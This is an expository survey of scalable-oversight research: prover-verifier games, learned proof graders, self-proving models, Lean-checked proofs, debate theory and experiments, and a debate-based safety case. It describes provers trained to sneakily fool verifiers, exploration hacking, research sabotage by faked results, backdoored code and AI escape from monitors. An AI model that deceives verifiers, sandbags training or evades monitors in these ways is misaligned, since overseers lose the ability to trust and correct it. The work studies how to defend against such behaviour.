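Whether the game leads to a sound protocol depends on which network's strategy is fixed first. Suppose half the images contain a plus and the verifier can't find one unaided. The prover's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes".

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. Honest coordinates would let the verifier tell the two kinds of image apart, and the penalty on images without a plus would grow without limit as $p$ approached zero. With uninformative messages, the verifier can do no better than output "yes" with probability one half, so the penalty is always $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

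If the verifier commits to a rule first, the prover can look for the message that works best against it. So the verifier does best with a rule that accepts genuine proofs and never accepts a false claim, whatever the message. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided the problem has such a protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the opposite order in prover-estimator debate.

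If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the image. Otherwise it could choose "always answer yes" for an image with a plus and "always answer no" for one without, and would never learn to check anything.

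These results describe equilibria, which training may not reach. Anil and colleagues showed that gradient-based training converges to a verifier-first equilibrium, but only in a toy game about a single bit and only from a nearby starting point. Their experiments on two algorithmic tasks were more encouraging. After training, they froze the verifier and optimized messages to fool it, and its rule held up. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

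### Solutions that people can check

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had noticed that when they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it solved more problems but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. They therefore trained it in rounds:

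1. A small verifier, with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky one for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

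The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one example from late in training, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly, divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. Its only error is the division, which should give 2.875, so the flatmates need three gallons and owe $75 each.

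Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. People became slower and less accurate as the model trained for correctness alone. With the helpful prover, their accuracy rose from round to round and ended level with their accuracy on the model's original solutions, which resembled human-written ones. The helpful prover also solved far more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as 60% of problems solved by the helpful prover and 80% by the model trained only for correctness.

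Surprisingly, writing for a small model also helped people. However, anybody who can do school mathematics could have solved these problems with a little more time, so the experiment tested judges who lacked time rather than ability. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

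The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with as much computing power as the prover did not grow more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues proved a version of the verifier-first theorem for provers that can be any function, but they could try only a few attacks on their actual verifiers. Some attacks succeeded against the verifier a thousandth the prover's size until the fourth round. The method also needs a correct answer for every training problem.

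Kim and Lee avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answers. With small models, accuracy on test problems was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% after translation, and 22.3% for a single model trained in roughly the earlier way. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation can also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, so it may show that the answer is right without showing how the solver reached it.

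### Longer conversations and worst cases

A single message limits the game to problems in NP. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier ask questions over many rounds, which in theory lets it check problems in PSPACE, or in NEXP with two provers that can't communicate. They also found that Anil and colleagues' theorem depends on restricting the networks' strategies. Without those restrictions, an equilibrium may be unsound, and a sound protocol may not be an equilibrium.

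Hammond and Adam-Day solve this by scoring the verifier on its worst error instead of its average error. A verifier that a prover can fool on one input in a million has a very low average error, but it isn't sound. They proved that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, networks trained with worst-case scoring form one if and only if they are at an approximate verifier-first equilibrium.

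No finite set of examples reveals the worst case. In theory, a third network could search for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, but Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training in their experiments. In one experiment, GPT-4o argued about whether a short program met its specification, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini decided. Half the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. But when Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses in its training data with the correct answers, the lone verifier also became much more accurate, so part of the gain may reflect a poorly trained baseline.

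They caution that the method does not guarantee safety in its current form. It also trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and the powerful model might then be able to mislead people too.

### Models that grade proofs

Later work applied learned verifiers to much harder mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. Experts first graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and a verifier learned to predict the grades and list the flaws.

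Such a verifier can earn full reward even when it invents a flaw. For example, it might give a zero for an imaginary error in the second step of a proof that deserves a zero because of a gap in the third. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws the verifier lists exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's original reward by the reward from this check, so inventing a flaw now reduced the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting grades stayed the same.

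The same arrangement replaced human graders. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several reports, and the second model voted on whether the flaws in them were real. A proof received a low grade if the vote upheld enough reports giving that grade, and a 1 if no report found a real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, the models did all the grading, and spot checks showed that their grades agreed well with experts' grades.

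On the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. Human experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

As with the votes in amplification, repeated checks help only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If each check has an independent 90% chance of missing a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Models' verdicts do vary somewhat. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that, for each of two open models, the share of proofs given the same verdict on every attempt fell slowly as the number of attempts rose from one to seven.

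Another worry is that a model might be lenient towards its own work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of a proof-checking program and found no sign of this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3 (2025), while o3 did worse on its own proofs (81%) than on Gemini's (92%). A verifier that errs around one time in ten is useful in training but far from sound.

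There are theorems about learning a sound verifier from examples, but they require a great deal of data. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a verifier whose correct rule belongs to a known finite list $H$. After $m$ examples of valid reasoning, the share of valid solutions that it wrongly rejects is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

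$$\frac{|H|+\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

About a trillion rules fit in 40 bits, so even for rules this simple, the bound is useful only with more than a trillion examples.

### A verifier that nobody trains

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), the verifier is an ordinary program that its designers prove sound before training starts. On any input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, however powerful the prover. A model is "$\beta$-Self-Proving" if, on inputs from a given distribution, it gives an answer and gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least $\beta$. Its answers on that distribution are then correct with probability at least $\beta-s$. More importantly, the bound $s$ applies to each answer a user checks with the verifier, even if the model is bad or the input is unusual.

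The experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7. It can prove this with the numbers 2 and −5, because

$$2\times 91-5\times 35=7.$$

Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 7. The verifier only has to check that the equation holds and that 7 divides both numbers. If the model output 1 instead, no pair of coefficients would work, because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 7.

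A small network learned to give the right divisor for 99.8% of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, but proving the answers was harder. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. Training on proofs that included intermediate steps of the calculation gave the best result, 96.0%. That model's answers were right 98.6% of the time, so the verifier rejected a few correct answers that lacked a valid proof, but it never accepted a wrong answer.

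Amit and colleagues also proved that learning from accepted proofs produces a model that can prove nearly all its answers, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. If training falls short, the user gets fewer accepted answers, while the protection against wrong ones stays the same. In the other methods, soundness itself has to come from training:

| Method | Verifier | What the theorems establish | What training must supply |
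|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Learned | Verifier-first equilibria are complete and sound if provers can be any function | Readable solutions and a verifier that resists deception |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Learned | Verifier-first equilibria are valid proof systems under worst-case scoring | An approximate equilibrium |
| Shao and colleagues | Learned | Nothing about soundness | Accurate grading |
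| Amit and colleagues | Fixed | No prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above $s$ | A model that can prove its answers |

Fixing the verifier is also the most restrictive choice. Chen and colleagues point out that self-proving models apply to computations that already have interactive proofs, while their own single-prover protocols extend such proofs to some computations that consult people.

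### Ten thousand agents and one proof checker

Formal mathematics meets that restriction and is the clearest case of a weak judge checking a very large amount of work. A proof checker such as Lean is a fixed program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs for Lean as self-proving models.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than 3,000 years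 of full-time work to read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Lean needs none of those messages. It checks only the finished formal proof, so it doesn't matter whether the prover was honest, lucky or trying to deceive. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. In complexity theory, the proof corresponds to the single message a prover sends to the verifier in NP, with no second prover, conversation or sampling.

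The judge has little work to do because the prover does more. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it. A commenter on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that the computing cost one or two million dollars. The post had estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same job, which the commenter thought would cost about ten times as much.

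Lean establishes that the formal statement is true, but people still have to judge whether it expresses the question they meant to ask, as with the new satisfiability algorithms. The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions. Two would show that smooth flow always continues, and two would show that it can break down. OpenAI assigned the two pairs to separate groups of agents. The agents proved the two breakdown versions, in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. Scientific American calls this force an often-overlooked part of the problem. Somebody who took the question to be about a fluid with no outside force would need a different theorem, and Lean cannot detect that mismatch.

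A small error in the statement could make the result worthless. If the statement had left out the condition that the force must be smooth, a prover could have used an infinitely strong force to make the fluid infinitely fast, and Lean would have accepted the proof. To rule out such errors, a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, including those of a smooth force, finite energy and a solution of the equations. These are much shorter than the proof, but checking them takes expertise, and Lean gives no warning if a definition is wrong.

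The same problem arises with proofs about software. Another commenter on the blog post argued that for security policies or limits on liability in automated contracts, the hard work for people is writing the statement to be proved, but that when proofs are easy to produce, it is easier to revise the statement and try again. In the fluid example, a mathematician who had forgotten the smoothness condition would get back a proof that uses an infinite force, and could see from it what to add.

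## What the theorems assume about judges and training

The proof checker Lean applies its rules correctly every time and needs no training. When the judge is a person and the provers are language models, a theorem has to assume that the person judges well enough and that training produces the strategies the theorem describes.

### Errors that judges share

Asking several people, like taking several votes on a step in amplification, removes only independent errors. If 15 judges each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

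$$\sum_{j=8}^{15}\binom{15}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,15-j}\approx 0.95.$$

If everybody instead gets the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time. On a question that only 40% of people get right, a majority of 15 is right about 21% of the time, which is worse than one person.

People share errors for many reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation during training to leave an AI agent's mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

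In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a debate protocol that tolerates shared errors if they are rare. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One of the two debaters, Bob, may choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the human answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any replacement Bob could make.

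Bob's set is usually far too large to write down, so the protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asks him about each question as it comes up. It restores Cliff to his saved state every time so that he can't adapt his choices to the debate, and it samples questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many human answers. Cliff must have thought through a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

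The share $\varepsilon$ also depends on which questions one counts. Suppose people misjudge one in 1,000 of the questions they ordinarily meet. Skilled debaters may bring the judge only strange questions, and people could misjudge most of those. Developers could instead count errors among the questions that debates actually end with, which they can identify from the debaters' behaviour. But they would still be assuming that people rarely get those questions wrong.

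A commenter used an analogy to raise another difficulty. In it, a judge can say whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could reject the judge's answers about every relevant program. Alice would then lose even if she were right, unless she could prove her answer without the judge. For Alice to have a chance, $\varepsilon$ has to refer to questions close to the dispute, and people's error rate on those is the hardest to know.

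The commenter also asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ for questions with no known answers. The replies suggested giving some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time and comparing the results. They also suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful, then lowering it a little. This second method would set $\varepsilon$ by how much error debate can tolerate, not by how often people are wrong.

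### Checks that people misapply

In the oracle model, human judgment defines the correct answer, so the theorem can't count any judgment as an error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats each claim as true or false regardless of what the judge thinks, and gives separate bounds for two ways a check can fail. A correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least $c$.

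In the paper's main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The claim breaks into a list of requirements, such as that a speaker's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. With 100 requirements, a single clash escapes a correct check 99% of the time, so $q$ is 0.99. Allowing for the organizer's own mistakes, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

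$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q).$$

The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. She accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$. The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its replies to everything she has asked. It also proves that she accepts a true claim with probability at least

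$$(a\,c)^{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of checks and $a$ is the lowest chance, in any round, that the model supplies adequate evidence.

More checks strengthen one of these guarantees but weaken the other, because each check could reject a true claim by mistake. With $\delta$ at 5% and $c$ at 0.9, the organizer needs 332 checks. Even if the model always supplies the right entries, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is $0.9^{332}$, or less than one in a quadrillion. With $c$ at 0.999, she needs 299 checks and the guarantee rises to 74%. Random checking is a poor choice in this example anyway, because she could go through all 100 requirements twice with only 200 checks. With $c$ at 0.9, she would then overlook a clash both times at most 1% of the time.

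Random checks are more useful when each one covers the whole claim. To verify the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply everything out or use a quick random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The paper compares the two methods for the same total effort. A person who multiplies everything out correctly 93.8% of the time will accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. With five quick tests, each easier to carry out, the person will accept a wrong product up to 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on people.

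The bound $c$ is also much stronger than a bound on average performance. It has to hold at every point in the conversation, even if the model answers accurately but presents the evidence in the most confusing way it can find. An organizer who reads 99% of entries correctly could still have a $c$ near zero if some layout reliably misleads her and the model finds it.

### Learning how the judge decides

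Theorems about equilibria describe models that already play as well as they can. Training has to reach that point by trial and error, in a game with too many possible arguments to list.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, give conditions under which this is feasible. They measure a player's regret, meaning how much more it would have won over $T$ debates by using the best single strategy all along. If one side's gain is the other's loss and both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. With $N$ possible strategies, total regret can be as low as a constant times

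$$\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

For statements of 1,000 bits, $N$ is about $10^{301}$, but $\ln N$ is only 693. Ignoring the constant factor, the average regret after a million debates would be about 0.026 of a win per debate.

To achieve this, each debater needs an oracle that adds random noise to the scores and then finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. Without the noise, an efficient algorithm's regret can grow as $\sqrt N$, which is far too fast for debate. Most of the difficulty lies in the oracle, because it has to search every possible argument and determine how the judge would have ruled on each.

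In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) consider games in which only $r$ of the $N$ strategies are good, as when most strings of words are neither grammatical nor relevant. Their algorithm limits swap regret, which is how much a player could have gained by replacing every use of one strategy with another. The bound over $T$ debates grows as $\sqrt{T r^3\log r}$ and doesn't depend on $N$. It is informative only if $T$ is larger than $r^3\log r$. With a million good strategies, that means more than $10^{19}$ debates, and there are surely more than a million relevant things to say in a language.

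Both papers treat the judge's verdicts as a fixed table that the oracle can search, and assume the equilibrium answer is correct. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who know that the judge follows one rule from a given set, but not which one. For each new question, one debater, the Proposer, gives a yes-or-no answer and argues for it, and the other, the Responder, replies. The debaters then learn the judge's verdict on that debate, but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

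How training scores the debaters matters a great deal. Suppose the same question comes up every day, and the Proposer can support either answer with argument X or argument Y. One argument is decisive, meaning that if the Proposer uses it, the judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer uses the other, the judge agrees with the Responder. Nobody knows in advance which argument is decisive.

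For a Responder that minimises its worst-case losses, agreeing with everything is as good as any other strategy, because a perfect Proposer would beat it every day whatever it did. With probability one quarter, the Proposer starts with the false answer and the argument that isn't decisive. The Responder then agrees, the judge accepts the answer, and this repeats every day after that. If training instead penalises the Responder only for debates it lost but could have won, its best strategy is always to argue the opposite. The Proposer then gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before it finds the right combination.

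Lechner and colleagues also show that cooperative debaters can succeed where adversarial ones fail, even with the better scoring. In their example, the judge always reveals the answer to one recurring question, whatever the debaters say. There is an endless supply of other questions, and everybody knows the answer to each is no. But a Proposer defending "no" against a good Responder has to guess which of two arguments the judge likes. It loses half of these debates, so no strategy can guarantee losing less than half of all debates. A Proposer that tosses a coin whenever the recurring question comes up still achieves the best possible guarantee, but if that question comes up every day, half its answers are wrong. Two debaters who work together to avoid wrong answers make at most one mistake.

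This is a narrow argument for cooperation. A Proposer that remembered the answer to the recurring question would also meet the worst-case guarantee, and would make at most one mistake. The example therefore shows a weakness in judging strategies only by their worst case. Nobody can directly reward cooperative debaters for reaching their goal, either, because the true answers stay hidden. People use opposing debaters partly because it is possible to see which one won.

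The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that cooperative debaters must make in the worst case when the judge always follows her rule. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there are sets of rules for which $k$ wrong verdicts can force any learner to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average, so $dk$ is the correct bound up to a constant factor.

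In ordinary online learning, where the learner receives the correct answer after each question, $k$ corrupted answers cause about $k$ mistakes, plus terms of order $\sqrt{kd}$ and $d$. With $d=10$ and $k=100$, that is roughly 140 mistakes, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 in debate. Over 100,000 questions in debate, a judge who is wrong 0.1% of the time could therefore produce a model that is wrong about 1% of the time. A single wrong verdict can make the learner discard the judge's true rule, and without the correct answers the learner may not detect the error.

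### Knowledge or computing power

The complexity theorems treat the difference between judge and model as one of computing power, but Lechner and colleagues think it probably isn't. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. If so, even a superhuman model is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature rather than solved a problem of this kind. A model's advantage over people would then be mostly that it has learned facts about the world that they haven't.

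*Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, treats a trained model as an efficient but non-uniform computation, meaning one that comes with stored information that may have been very hard to find. In a neural network, the weights hold that information.

Supporters of the complexity models reply that the classes don't predict what AI will be able to solve. In the analogy, P stands for whatever people can judge unaided, and the theorems show how far people's judgments could in principle guide a model. If a judge limited to P can supervise answers to every problem in PSPACE, her limited ability need not be what constrains oversight, even if models never get near PSPACE. On this reading, the physics argument that no machine can solve problems outside P becomes the false claim that no machine can solve problems that people can't.

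The reply is right about what the theorems were for, but Alice would support a claim based on computing power differently from one based on knowledge. She can write down the steps of a computation or quote a document she has read. But if she relies on a learned skill, such as recognising a mistranslated sentence, she may have no short argument to give, and the theorems cover only arguments that people can check.

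People also disagree about what happens when the debaters use concepts that the judge doesn't have. Some supporters of debate believe a judge could understand any such concept with enough time and explanation. They also hope to keep the gap in ability between judge and debaters small by using each generation of models to help oversee a slightly stronger one. Critics answer that people already fail to explain ideas to one another across much smaller gaps. Supporters reply that arguments between people are far shorter than the explanations they have in mind, and that debaters have to convince only the judge, not each other.

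Neither side has strong evidence. But if the judge needs unlimited explanation, the efficiency results lose much of their value.

### From theorems to a safety case

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not control what else a debate conveys to the judge. A developer arguing that a system is safe also has to show that training worked, that the system's behaviour lasts and that its remaining errors do little harm.

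*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would be needed for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

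The developers train the agent with prover-estimator debate and keep training it while it is in use. They hope its answers will match those of $M$, a computation far too large to run. $M$ would expand every argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide every branch.

The safety case has four main claims. The table lists what each one needs and how matters stand in late 2026:

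| Claim | What it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as possible | Efficient debaters who play this well exist | Proved, with a very large bound on Bob's size |
| | Training has stopped improving them | Empirical |
| | They have not settled on a worse way of playing | Open |
| 2. Debaters who play this well are mostly correct | Their answers match those of $M$, give or take small errors | Proved for stable arguments |
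| | A tree of arguments leads to the truth | Open |
| | People, and the model that imitates them, judge the last step well | Empirical |
| | Small errors do not change what $M$ concludes | Open |
| 3. The error rate stays low in use | Continued training corrects any drift | Empirical |
| 4. The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Empirical, from expert analysis of threats |
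| | The agent is unlikely to take that many in one run | A calculation, if the other claims hold |

The theorems cover only two of the ten rows. Buhl and colleagues published the sketch in May 2025, shortly before the protocol appeared. Until the correction of July 2026, a developer following the sketch could have cited an invalid proof.

The most serious gap under the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model might deliberately avoid certain strategies, such as a strong counterargument, so that training never reinforces them. Training would then appear to have finished although better strategies remained. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking. Their evidence that ordinary training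 could find the equilibrium at all is also weak, because it comes from efficient methods for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that.

Under the second claim, Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Random errors should average out over training, so the safety case needs a limit on systematic errors. In mathematics, developers can compare human verdicts with known answers, but people may do worse on questions without known answers. A second model also has to imitate the judges, and it might deliberately misrepresent them. Even with perfect judges, some truths may be impossible to defend step by step. They mention "research taste", the sense of which projects are promising, which is a form of the knowledge Lechner and colleagues have in mind.

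The fourth claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, a run will contain about ten and practically never 50. But the average is also ten if one run in five contains 50 bad actions and the others contain none. The case therefore needs a limit on the errors in a single run, which a low average doesn't provide. As a further safeguard, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper $n$ times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time, though this doesn't catch errors that every debate misses.

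Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques", and they limit it to settings where a few errors do little damage. If a single action could be catastrophic, the third and fourth claims fail because retraining the agent afterwards would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on several candidate actions before the agent takes one, but they are far from confident that this would work.

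Combining studies that share a weakness remains difficult even in the low-stakes case. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, argue that debate may therefore not work for automated alignment research. They also expect AI-generated studies to share more of their mistakes with one another than human studies do, since the agents that produce them may have the same weights and training data.

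## Experiments with human and model judges

To test whether debate helps a weak judge, an experimenter needs debaters who are measurably stronger than the judge, and questions with known answers. The experimenter must also compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with her accuracy when she answers alone and when a single adviser helps her. Ideally, the experimenter can also widen the gap between judge and debaters, because the theorems cover a judge of fixed ability facing debaters of any strength.

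Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual single-adviser comparison, which they call consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One expert argues for an answer picked by coin toss, so half the time the expert is defending something false, and the judge can ask questions. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, which can teach a model to sound right instead of being right. Consultancy is easy to beat, since a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. Debate also gives the judge two experts instead of one, so *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds double consultancy, in which two experts argue separately and the judge reads both.

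Most studies create the gap between debaters and judge by letting only the debaters read the story that the question is about. This resembles the theorem about how few bits a judge needs to read, because the debaters choose which short quotations she sees. But anybody who read the story could answer the question, so the debaters need no more computing power than the judge. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a judge can check a computation that she could never carry out herself.

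### Hidden texts

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier given only a few pixels. Two programs with access to the whole picture argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Debates in ordinary language took longer to show a benefit. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the first experiments with people, in 2022, used debates of only one or two turns, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and let the judge decide when to stop. The questions concerned science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters,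 and the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of a story per round. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). The comparison was not fully controlled, because the team added consultancy four months after it began collecting debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy.

In 46% of the cases where a judge got a human debate wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The theorems assume that the honest debater always plays well enough to win.

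*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models made judges more accurate. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

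This is the best experimental support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. However, a program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, so a dishonest debater couldn't pass off invented quotations as real. Without an opponent, true claims may be little more persuasive than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their first answer, models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth.

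In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and added tasks with no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Judges did better with debate than alone when a text was hidden from them, but the results were mixed when they could see everything the debaters saw. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from showing judges evidence they lacked, rather than from helping them check an argument.

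### Widening the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the outcome of oversight changes with the difference in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in four games. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

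| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw inserted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate does less than two percentage points better than guessing. It appears to do far better than the other games because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

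The 400-point gap is also wider than any that Engels and colleagues tested. Their models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a spread of 274, so the figures come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections.

The results for debate were more encouraging within the tested range. Judges with higher general ability did better on three of the four collections, while debaters with higher general ability were no more successful at misleading them. The same model argued both sides of each debate, so a stronger model improved both sides. With backdoor code, where nobody argues for the overseer, stronger models gained more as attackers than as auditors because they produced more working backdoors, though they did not hide them better.

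The success rates in the table allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If the overseer's rating at step $j$ is $G_j$ and the other model's is $H_j$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

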